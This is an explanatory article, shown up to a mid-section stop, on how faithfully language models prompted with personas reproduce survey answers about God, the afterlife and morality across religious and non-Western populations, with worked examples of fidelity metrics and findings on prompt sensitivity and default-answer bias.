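# How faithfully language models simulate the beliefs of religious and non-Western populations

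## Surveys of belief and the idea of simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. Silicon sampling uses a sample of simulated respondents to estimate what a population thinks. Political scientists tried simulating American voters this way in 2022. Market researchers and pollsters have since experimented with the method, mainly because simulated answers arrive within minutes and cost a small fraction of what fieldwork does.

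Simulated respondents are most attractive where ordinary surveys are slow, expensive or forbidden, and surveys of religion outside the West are often all three. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had to rely on data from Chinese universities and the Chinese state for *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), because China does not let foreign organisations run surveys there. A simulated sample is useful only if its answers resemble those of real people, and the practical way to check is to compare them with survey results. This comparison is difficult for questions about God, the afterlife and morality because the surveys themselves have problems.

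### How a language model answers a survey question

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but "bananas" is the more likely of the two after "Can you eat". To produce text, the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation.

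The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from more than 45 terabytes of text. A model at this stage continues documents, and it has no single point of view on religion because the likely continuation of a sermon differs from that of an atheist's blog.

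Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies and ratings of its responses so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and responds in a consistent manner. That consistency may also narrow the range of its survey answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, made a model's outputs less diverse. They do not claim that this effect explains why their own simulated answers varied so little.

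Researchers can get a multiple-choice answer from a model either by having it write one or by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Suchecki and Florès told their models to return one of the listed options word for word, then used a small program to convert the text into survey codes. Of 210,000 answers from each of two models, the program could not code 18 from one and 1 from the other. Argyle and colleagues used probabilities instead. They gave GPT-3 the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name, counting spelling variants such as "Donald" and "donald" together.

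The choice of method can change the result. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on "yes" and 40% on "no". The probabilities show a divided population, but if the researcher collects written answers and has set the model to always pick its most likely token, every answer will be "yes". Probabilities therefore carry more information than a written answer, but some companies that sell access to models don't reveal them.

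### Default answers, persona answers and knowledge of a population

The text that tells a model whom to answer as is the persona prompt. Suchecki and Florès wrote 14,000 of them, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 people from each of 28 countries. Their published example describes a Polish woman and ends with a question about climate change. Shortened, reworded and with the study's religion question in its place, it would run roughly like this:

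> Play the role of a consumer with the following profile. Country: Poland. Sex: female. Age: 47. Home: a small town. Schooling: 14 years. Work: employed. Health: good. Following traditions and customs: somewhat like me. Being free to decide for myself: very much like me. Now answer as this person would. How religious are you, on a scale from 0 to 10? Reply with the number only.

The full version lists 31 attributes, including 21 personal values, but does not list religion. The model has to infer how devout this woman is from her country, her age and what she cares about, whereas a study of, say, Indian Muslims would normally state the religion.

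If the prompt omits the profile and asks only how religious "you" are, the model gives its default answer. If it asks what share of Polish adults call themselves religious, the reply draws on the model's training data about Poland, perhaps including a published report of the same survey. Discussions of AI and religion often confuse these two kinds of answer with the persona answer, but evidence about one kind does not carry over to the others. A model whose default answers are secular may still answer quite differently when prompted to respond as a Polish Catholic. Similarly, stating the correct national percentage does not guarantee good simulated respondents, since on a question that splits a country 60 to 40, a model could report the split exactly and yet give the majority answer for every persona. Confusing the kinds of answer can also lead readers to overrate a model, because a simulated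 sample may match a well-known published figure only because the model has recalled it.

### Where silicon sampling came from

Argyle and colleagues, a team of political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, circulated their paper in September 2022, and a journal published it in 2023. They started from an obvious difficulty. The people who write the internet are not a representative sample of anyone, so a model trained on their text will not give representative answers if left to itself. The proposed correction takes one line of probability:

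P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is an answer, such as a vote, and B is a backstory, a short first-person description of someone's background. The share of a population that gives answer V is the average of the shares among people with each backstory, weighted by how common that backstory is, P(B). GPT-3's weights are wrong, so the study corrected them by taking backstories from real people in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and creating one simulated respondent for each person.

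The correction works only if P(V | B) is right, meaning the model gives the answers that people with a certain background really give. The authors called this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in particular human groups. They proposed four tests. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's background from the responses. The responses should follow naturally from the backstory in form and content, and should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. The authors set no numerical threshold and asked for repeated support across different data, measures and groups.

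GPT-3 did well on American politics. Given up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, it estimated the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the human survey. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020, which came after the model's training text ended. In another test, 2,873 people read short word lists describing Democrats and Republicans. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human-written.

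The averages obscure a large gap between strong partisans and pure independents. For strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time in all three elections. For pure independents in 2020, it matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Independents are hard for anyone to predict, as the paper notes. But the backstories included party and ideology, and knowing that a voter is a strong Republican is almost enough to guess the vote. Without that cue, the model predicted votes poorly. An election study cannot show whether a religious label is as informative for questions about heaven or karma.

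"Out of One, Many" limits its claims to the United States, disclaims any ability to simulate a specific individual, and says that researchers must test fidelity again for each topic and group. Its experiments used GPT-3 without the post-training that later assistants receive.

Later work has challenged much of this optimism. In the literature that Suchecki and Florès review, simulated averages match human ones on some questions but not others, answers vary too little, and results change with the wording of the prompt. They also reject the assumption, in the formula above, that the model in effect draws a random person from all those who fit the backstory. They argue that its answers are more like estimates of what a typical person with that profile would say. They ran their own tests in October 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, neither of which was among the strongest models at the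 time.

In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* from May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who directs the organisation's work on methods, said that Pew experiments with simulated respondents but never reports opinion from them. She listed technical faults, such as a tendency to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and allowed that AI may come to imitate people more accurately. She also objected that the point of a poll is to ask people, and better models would not remove that objection.

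### The surveys that serve as the human standard

The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated study of values, religion and morality, has the widest reach. Since 1981 it has collected answers from more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. National teams interview adults, usually face to face and at home, and samples must be drawn to cover at least 95% of a country's population, according to WVS Indonesia. Interviews take place in local languages. In South Africa in late 2024, fieldworkers interviewed 4,000 people in seven languages, as Riksbankens Jubileumsfond reports in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. The latest complete wave, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2021, and an eighth is under way.

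The WVS asks "Do you believe in God?", and the codebook entry for QoG Institute's *Belief in* lists two answers, yes and no. The joint EVS/WVS dataset, which combines the survey with its European sister study, also covers belief in life after death, hell and heaven, and the importance of God in one's life. For its moral questions, respondents rate acts, such as claiming government benefits without entitlement, on a scale from never justifiable to always justifiable.

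The fullest source for India is a Pew survey of 29,999 adults, interviewed face to face between November 2019 and March 2020 with a questionnaire written in English and translated into 16 languages (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues 2021, *Appendix A*). The team oversampled minorities so that there would be enough Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains to analyse, then weighted the results back to national proportions. The sample still included only 109 Jains, compared with 22,975 Hindus. About 86% of the people selected took part, which is a very high rate, but the survey did not cover the Kashmir Valley, where the authorities had imposed a shutdown. The team moved 480 planned interviews to other Muslim-majority areas.

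Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* draws on interviews with 10,390 adults, conducted in seven languages between June and September 2023. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in person in Vietnam. Earlier Pew surveys cover Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. For East Asia, Pew wrote new questions about ancestors, spirits in nature and offerings to deities, and placed less weight on standard questions about the importance of religion.

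Two Western surveys are also commonly used. The European Social Survey draws strict random samples of people aged 15 and over and interviews them in their national languages. Respondents rate how religious they are from 0 to 10, but the regular questionnaire does not cover God or the afterlife. The US General Social Survey has interviewed American adults since 1972, in English and more recently also in Spanish. It has included the religion questions of the ISSP, an international programme of shared survey modules, which let respondents express doubt where the WVS does not. Respondents choose among six statements about God, ranging from disbelief to certainty, and say whether they believe in life after death, heaven and hell "definitely" or "probably". They also say whether acts such as sex before marriage are always wrong, sometimes wrong or not wrong at all.

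### Why they are imperfect standards for religion

The number of people a survey counts as religious depends partly on how it translates "religion". The usual Chinese translation, *zongjiao*, came into use in the early twentieth century, when scholars needed a term for what they found in Western texts. Like *shūkyō* in Japanese and *jonggyo* in Korean, it refers to organised religion with clergy and official oversight, so visiting a temple to pray for good fortune may count as custom instead. Pew Research Center reports that in 2018 only 10% of Chinese adults named a religion when a national survey asked for their *zongjiao* belief, and 4% named Buddhism. In another survey that year, 33% said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva, an enlightened being whom many Buddhists venerate, and 47% believed in *fengshui*, the arrangement of spaces to bring harmony and luck. Estimates of the share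 of Chinese people who are religious in some sense range from under 10% to over 50%, depending on the source.

The WVS uses the word *zongjiao* in its Chinese questionnaire. This wording partly explains why only 3% of adults in mainland China call religion very important, the lowest share among the 32 large populations that Pew compared. Pew's own estimates have also changed with the definition. It once classed 52% of Chinese people as unaffiliated, based on identity, belief and practice together. For its 2025 global report, it switched to *zongjiao* identity alone because that measure compares best with other countries, as China Christian Daily's *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (2025) explains. A simulated Chinese sample with very few religious people is accurate under the newer measure but leaves out almost half the population under the older one.

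The word "God" is also hard to translate. Pew told its East Asian translators to find the most generic word available, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* lists the words they chose. The Japanese question uses *kami*, which is also the name for the spirits of wind and land in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion. The Vietnamese question uses *thần linh*, a phrase closer to "deities" or "spirits" than to a single creator. A model given the English question and the persona of a Japanese farmer is therefore answering a different question from the one the farmer answered.

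Changing the noun in a survey question can also change who counts as a believer. In Taiwan, 38% of people with no religion believe in god, but 73% of them believe in unseen beings such as deities or spirits, according to Pew Research Center's *Beliefs*, a chapter of the East Asian report. Near-unanimous answers can also hide differences in belief. According to Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about God* (2021), about 97% of Indians believe in God, but most Muslims said there is only one God, while 61% of Hindus chose "only one God with many manifestations" and 7% chose many gods. A yes-or-no question misses that difference, so a simulated sample could score almost perfectly on it without reproducing anything distinctive about Hindu belief.

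In East Asia, too, a person's religious affiliation, practice and beliefs do not always match. Pew Research Center found that 92% of Vietnamese adults with no religion had made an offering to their ancestors in the past year. Only 11% of Taiwanese adults call religion very important, but 87% believe in karma. Official statistics can also differ from surveys. Vietnam's 2019 census put Buddhists at 5% of the population, while Pew's survey put them at 38% of adults, apparently because the census counts only those who have formally registered. Religious labels are still informative. Among Taiwanese people who grew up Buddhist, 91% of those who still call themselves Buddhist go to temples, compared with 61% of those who no longer do so. But "no religion" in a persona prompt, taken in its American sense, steers a model towards simulating a religious sceptic, a kind of person who may be rare in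 Vietnam.

People also do not always report their beliefs candidly. In China, where the state restricts religious activity and the Communist Party regards religion as backward, Pew Research Center warns that some believers may hide their affiliation. In the United States, the pressure seems to be to hide unbelief instead. *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey that people mostly completed online or on paper with a parallel telephone survey. More people said they did not believe in God when there was no interviewer, while the share of believers changed little and slightly fewer people declined to answer. Some unbelievers would probably rather not answer than tell an interviewer that they do not believe.

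Most of the non-Western data come from interviews, so this kind of reticence probably affects the survey answers used to judge the models, though nobody has measured well by how much. A simulated respondent that came closer to private belief would therefore score worse than one that reproduced what people tell interviewers. A model also cannot reproduce refusals if the prompt requires it to pick an option. Nearly three in ten Japanese adults, for example, declined to answer the question on karma, perhaps because the term was unfamiliar.

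### What "non-Western" covers

In research on language models, "non-Western" usually means every country outside Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, though researchers differ on whether to include Latin America and Eastern Europe. The label helps describe the skew of English-language training text, but it is nearly useless for describing belief. India and Japan are both non-Western, but 97% of Indians believe in God, compared with 42% of Japanese. The United States falls between them at 83%. A model that understated belief in India and overstated it in Japan could still match the non-Western average.

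The label also carries an assumption about what needs measuring. Alan Cooperman, who directs Pew's religion research, has criticised the habit of studying such places "using Western perspectives" that emphasise God, formal identity and certain practices, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life*. Anyone who tests a model against the WVS is using questions with much the same emphasis.

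Countries are coarse categories too, because beliefs vary by region. Most Hindus in India's Northeast say there is only one God, while most Hindus elsewhere in the country say there is one God with many manifestations. In the South, 18% of Hindus say there are many gods, compared with 7% nationally. A persona prompt that specifies only an Indian Hindu does not distinguish between these groups.

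## How fidelity is measured, and how far the scores can be trusted

Researchers check simulated answers at two levels. Aggregate fidelity is how closely the answers match a population's averages or its spread of answers. Individual fidelity is how well a simulated respondent predicts the answers of the real person it represents. A simulation can have high aggregate fidelity but low individual fidelity, since mistakes about individuals may cancel out in a national average. Each level has several competing formulas, and the same answers can score well under one and poorly under another.

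### Matching a population's spread of answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the default answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American opinion on 1,498 questions from Pew polls. Their representativeness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model's distribution of answers is identical to the population's:

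Representativeness = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving answers along the scale, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. W is largest, at N − 1, when all the answers have to move from one end of the scale to the other, so dividing by N − 1 makes scales of different lengths comparable.

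Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey options usually have an order. If every person answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores the order would score them equally. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the score and compared them separately.

Suppose a survey asks how important God is in people's lives, and 70% answer "very", 20% "rather", 7% "not very" and 3% "not at all". A model answers "very" for everyone. To match the survey, 20% of the model's answers must move one step, 7% two steps and 3% three steps, so W is 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.43. Dividing W by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.86. The score does not show that the simulation leaves out the less devout 30% of the population. A model that guessed at random, spreading its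 answers evenly across the four options, would still score 0.64.

Many recent studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P is the share of people who choose each option, Q is the share of simulated respondents who choose it, and M is the average of P and Q. The results for the question about God follow.

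| Answers | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Representativeness (higher is better) | Jensen-Shannon (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| Model A: "very" for everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Model B: an even spread | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Model A is far better than random guessing by the first measure but hardly better by the second, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores how far apart the options are and penalises Model A for leaving three of them empty. Measures also disagree in practice. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested models on WVS questions in three languages and found only a weak correlation between two other common measures, mean squared distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which the Jensen-Shannon divergence is based.

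Even a random guesser scores 0.64, so a raw score means little without a comparison. Santurkar and colleagues used the same measure to compare human groups with each other. Each of the 60 demographic groups they examined was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models. Most of the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

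### Correlations across countries and across individuals

Comparative researchers often care more about order than about exact percentages. They want to know whether a model places Poland above Sweden on religiosity, for example. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the simulated values rise in a straight line with the real ones, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when the order is reversed:

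r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²]

For a correlation across country means, x is a country's real average answer, y is its simulated average, and the sums run over countries. For a correlation across individuals, x is one person's answer, y is the answer of the simulated respondent with that person's profile, and the sums run over people within a single country. The restriction to one country matters because a model that simulated Poles as more religious than Swedes, but gave everyone within each country the same answer, would still show a positive correlation in a sample that mixed the two.

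A model that rated every country two points too religious could still score a perfect correlation of 1, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar error in a test of two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. In the better-performing set-up, Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by between 0.36 and 1.40 scale points.

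Pooling different questions can also inflate the correlation. When Wang pooled all the questions and countries, the correlation was 0.82, but the median for a single question was 0.44. Some questions have scales from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, so the model's average answers correlate with the real ones across questions even if they don't reflect any differences between countries. A high correlation in a paper's abstract is therefore hard to interpret without checking whether it was calculated within one question or across several.

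### Differences between groups

A simulation can also get the overall numbers right and the differences between groups badly wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure this with eta-squared (η²), the share of all the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

It is 0 if knowing someone's group is no help in predicting the answer and 1 if the group settles it. The stereotyping index is the difference between the simulated and the real value:

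Stereotyping index = η² (model) − η² (people)

Suppose a population is split equally between two groups, such as religious and secular voters, and 60% of one group and 50% of the other support a policy. Overall support is 55%. Each group is 5 points from that figure, so the variation between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variation of a yes-or-no answer with 55% support is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so group membership explains about 1% of it. If a simulation puts support at 95% in one group and 10% in the other, overall support is 52.5%, the variation between groups is 0.425² = 0.181 and the total is 0.249. Group membership then explains about 72% of the variation, and the stereotyping index is the difference between the two shares, 0.71. The simulation's overall figure is still only 2.5 points off, so its representativeness score would be 0.975.

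Some real results are nearly as extreme as the invented ones. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks in the US General Social Survey, but explained up to 67% in Chen and colleagues' simulations. Because η² treats answer codes as numbers, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cramér's V, a measure of association that uses only categories, and again found that models usually exaggerated the link. An index of zero does not guarantee accuracy. The index would be exactly zero if the simulation had swapped the two groups, with 50% support where the survey found 60% and 60% where it found 50%.

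Simulated answers can differ less between or within groups than real answers do, which is called flattening, or more between groups, which is called caricature. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes flattening between countries, with models placing nearly all of them close together near the middle of the scale. Average error is a poor measure of flattening, because a model that gives every country the same moderate answer is never very far from any country's real answer.

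Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that separates the two. For each question, they average the answer distributions of all the countries, then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence of each country from that average. The mean of these values over questions and countries is the cultural divergence, and the score compares the simulated value with the real one:

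Cultural divergence preservation = divergence between simulated countries / divergence between real countries

A result below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. The percentages exaggerate the underlying differences because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gaps between answers. When Chae and colleagues moved real WVS answers 20% of the way towards the international average, the score fell to 62%, and at 40% it fell to 34%. A score of 25% therefore corresponds to gaps of about half their real size.

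The same experiment showed that the standard measure, Jensen-Shannon error, barely detects the loss of differences between countries. Erasing every difference between the six countries, so that Kenyans and Germans gave identical answers, produced an error only 9% as large as the language models' typical error. Four open models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-27B, then each simulated 300 respondents per country. Prompts that named only the country produced caricature, with scores from 184% to 501%. Long profiles with details of work, personality, religion and hobbies produced flattening, with scores from 14% to 59%. Yet the long profiles had the lowest Jensen-Shannon error in six of eight comparisons, so a researcher choosing a prompt by that error alone would usually have picked the one that erased the most difference between countries.

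The profiles may be part of the cause. The program drew their attributes from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans may have had much the same mix of religions. The WVS part of the test also had only six questions, including one on abortion but none on God. Like the stereotyping index, the measure captures the size of the differences but not their direction, so swapping two countries' positions would not change the result.

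### Why a score needs a baseline

A score of 59% correct predictions could be impressive or worthless, depending on how easy people's answers are to predict. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table from half of the real respondents in each survey. The table gives the most common answer among people who share characteristics such as country, age group, sex and education, and uses a broader group when too few people match. They then tested the table and four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B) on the other half.

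On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model did no better. On 16 WVS questions, including one on how important God is in the respondent's life, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right between 17% and 25% of the time when asked for a single answer. The size of this gap depends on the scoring, because many WVS questions use ten-point scales and a near miss counts as wrong. The average miss was 1.74 points for the table and 1.83 for the best model, so the models were often close but no more accurate than the table.

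Similar baselines exist for countries. Wang estimated each country's average from those of the other countries in its region. These estimates had a median correlation of 0.55 with the real averages, compared with 0.44 for the better language model. Their typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. For individuals within a country, an ordinary regression on five demographic variables reached a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.028 for the best combination of language model and prompt.

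Baselines such as a country's lookup table need the survey data that silicon sampling is supposed to replace, so a simulation that does worse than them may still be useful where no survey exists. The average of neighbouring countries is a fairer comparison because it uses no answers from the country in question, and it beat the model's estimates of level on 41 of the 42 questions. This method suits Europe well but may do worse in parts of Asia, where neighbouring countries often have very different religions and some have few surveys. An old survey of the same country, if one exists, would be a more demanding comparison there.

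### How question format changes the answers

All of these measures take the model's answers as given. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) showed how much those answers can depend on the layout of the question. The study gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, covering plain facts such as sex, health insurance and income. Following the standard method of the time, the researchers labelled the options A, B and so on and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter.

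Every model's answers depended substantially on which option was labeled A. In the paper's example, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and "no" 0.11. With the options swapped, "yes" gets 0.15 and "no" 0.80. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 and averaging the two "yes" values implies that about 52% of the population gave birth that year.

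When the researchers averaged over all orders of the answer choices, the models without post-training spread their answers almost evenly across the choices on every question. The answers of models with post-training varied more but were not much closer to those of real Americans. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This result helps to explain why some studies report that models are far too certain while others report that they answer almost at random. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, found that an OpenAI model often put more than 99% of its probability on one option. A model that always picks A would fit both descriptions, because it looks certain in any single ordering of the options but its answers are evenly spread over all orderings.

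Near-random answers also distort comparisons between groups. An even spread of answers scores 0.64 against the devout population in the earlier example but would score 0.95 against a population that splits 30/25/25/20, so a careless reader might conclude that the model represents the second population's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in Pew and WVS questions, where models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without post-training were most aligned with Protestants and Roman Catholics, among other groups. These were also the religious groups whose answers on those polls came closest to an even spread.

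Most of those models are now obsolete, and newer ones are steadier, but the problem remains. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 10% of answers to the American questions changed, as did 14% to 23% of answers to the WVS questions. Repeating the American questions with identical prompts changed only 1% to 3% of answers. Survey respondents are also sensitive to the order of options, but they tend to favour those near the top of a list, whereas the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested favoured the letter A even when it was not at the top.

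### Cultural comparisons under small changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that changing a question's format often shifted a model's answers by more than real answers varied between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from the WVS and Pew that people in 15 countries had answered. One test reversed the order of the options, and another asked for either the number of an option or its full text.

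The team also prompted the models to answer as people from each country. The average distance between a model's answers and those of real people was 6.1 times the average distance between real countries' answers. An automated search for better prompts reduced this to 1.9 times, so on average, real countries' answers were still closer to each other than the models' answers were to those of real people. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because a model that must choose a single option can rarely match a national average that falls between two options.

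In a third experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries above others. The original study had forced the model to choose between two groups of people. GPT-4o again ranked nationalities when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a neutral option was added, it chose that option every time. Post-training may have taught the model to pick the neutral answer whenever it is available, so that answer isn't necessarily the truer one. Still, a study that used only one of the two scales would have reported either a strong bias or none. Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their designs in advance.

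Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the noise directly. They asked 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map, with one axis from survival values to self-expression and another from traditional to secular values. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small open models from the United States, Europe and China, and AceGPT, which its developers trained for Arabic. The prompts said only that the model was a human being, in 30 versions that varied in tone and phrasing. A separate test repeated one prompt ten times. For each model and question, the authors calculated:

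Noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across repeated runs + standard deviation across rewordings) / standard deviation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This was true of 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question for which the ratio could be calculated. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved another. Newer or larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly stable overall, but when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the first version.

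The question on the importance of God was about average, with a median ratio of 0.95. In an earlier round, the researchers had asked about "the role of God" instead, to get around refusals by AceGPT, and the median was 1.45, the worst of the ten. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that even capitalizing "God" changed the distribution of some models' answers.

The ratio has a weakness as a test of cultural fidelity, because its "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models were wrong in the same way, the signal would be small and the ratio high, however consistent each model was. A high ratio therefore means that the models cannot be reliably ranked by how traditional they are, but it does not show that their shared position on the map is an effect of wording.

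### What better elicitation fixes

Defenders of these methods reply that much of the instability comes from poor ways of questioning the models. They argue that single answers hide a population's divisions, and that the probabilities of answer letters are a poor substitute for public opinion. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the second point by testing models on a biased coin. The models' token probabilities were badly off, but the models came much closer when asked to state the odds or write out 30 flips. They use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between what a model can state and what it produces when sampled. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages for this reason.

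Asking a model for the probability of each answer, instead of a single choice, can greatly improve aggregate fidelity. When Chen and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from real WVS answers fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Other remedies are averaging over many paraphrases and labelling the ends of a numeric scale in words. Without such labels, Wang's models ranked countries backwards on some questions. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four much stronger models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) for percentages and averaged them over ten runs. The models generally placed 40 countries close to their latest WVS positions. The paper also cites earlier work in which the percentages that models stated under different wordings of a prompt correlated above 0.96. This is good evidence of stability,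 though a correlation would not reveal a wording that moved all the percentages in the same direction.

Small models often fail to return usable percentages. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1-8B failed on 85% of the WVS prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40%, while the two larger models had no failures. Ten-point scales, which the WVS uses for the importance of God and for its moral questions, were unstable in the pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine*.

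The reply still tests only the model's knowledge of the population when the prompt asks about a whole country, as in the study by Daryani and colleagues. Chen and colleagues instead asked for percentages for a person with a given profile, and found that the improvement did not carry over to individuals or groups. Sonnet's accuracy on the WVS rose from 24% to 28%, still far below the lookup table's 39%, and its median stereotyping index barely changed, from 0.107 to 0.103. For Llama 3.3-70B, the index fell by more than half but remained above zero.

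The Western lean of default answers has also held up, at least in English. Two of the 12 models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster. The models' exact positions are much less reliable. A change of tone could easily reverse a claim that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Japan, as well as many published rankings of models by cultural alignment. Even two identical runs of Wang's simulation differed by about 0.06 in the correlation for a typical question, so smaller differences between models or prompts are best ignored.

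## What models answer on religion when given no persona

Early audits of default answers described language models as Western, educated and mostly secular in outlook, and many later papers repeat this description. It has held up fairly well for values in general, but the evidence on religion is thinner and more mixed. Results on religion depend on whether researchers collect multiple-choice answers or read the advice a model writes.

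### The first audits

Santurkar and colleagues reported a representativeness score for each religious group in their American polls. The table compares OpenAI's davinci and AI21's j1-grande, which had no post-training, with the same companies' later models, which had been trained on human feedback or instructions.

| US group | davinci | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) |
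|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.811 | 0.797 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| Jewish | 0.772 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Muslim | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Buddhist | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| Hindu | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.793 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.781 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.789 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

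Catholics and Protestants were among the groups closest to OpenAI's davinci, while agnostics and atheists were closest to its text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-003 was further from every group than davinci was from any of them, and the distance grew least for atheists. The groups also barely differed on text-davinci-003, with only 0.022 between the closest and the furthest. AI21's models show no such reversal. With or without post-training, Catholics were among the closest groups and atheists among the furthest. Comparing the two OpenAI models also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because text-davinci-003 was built on a different base model.

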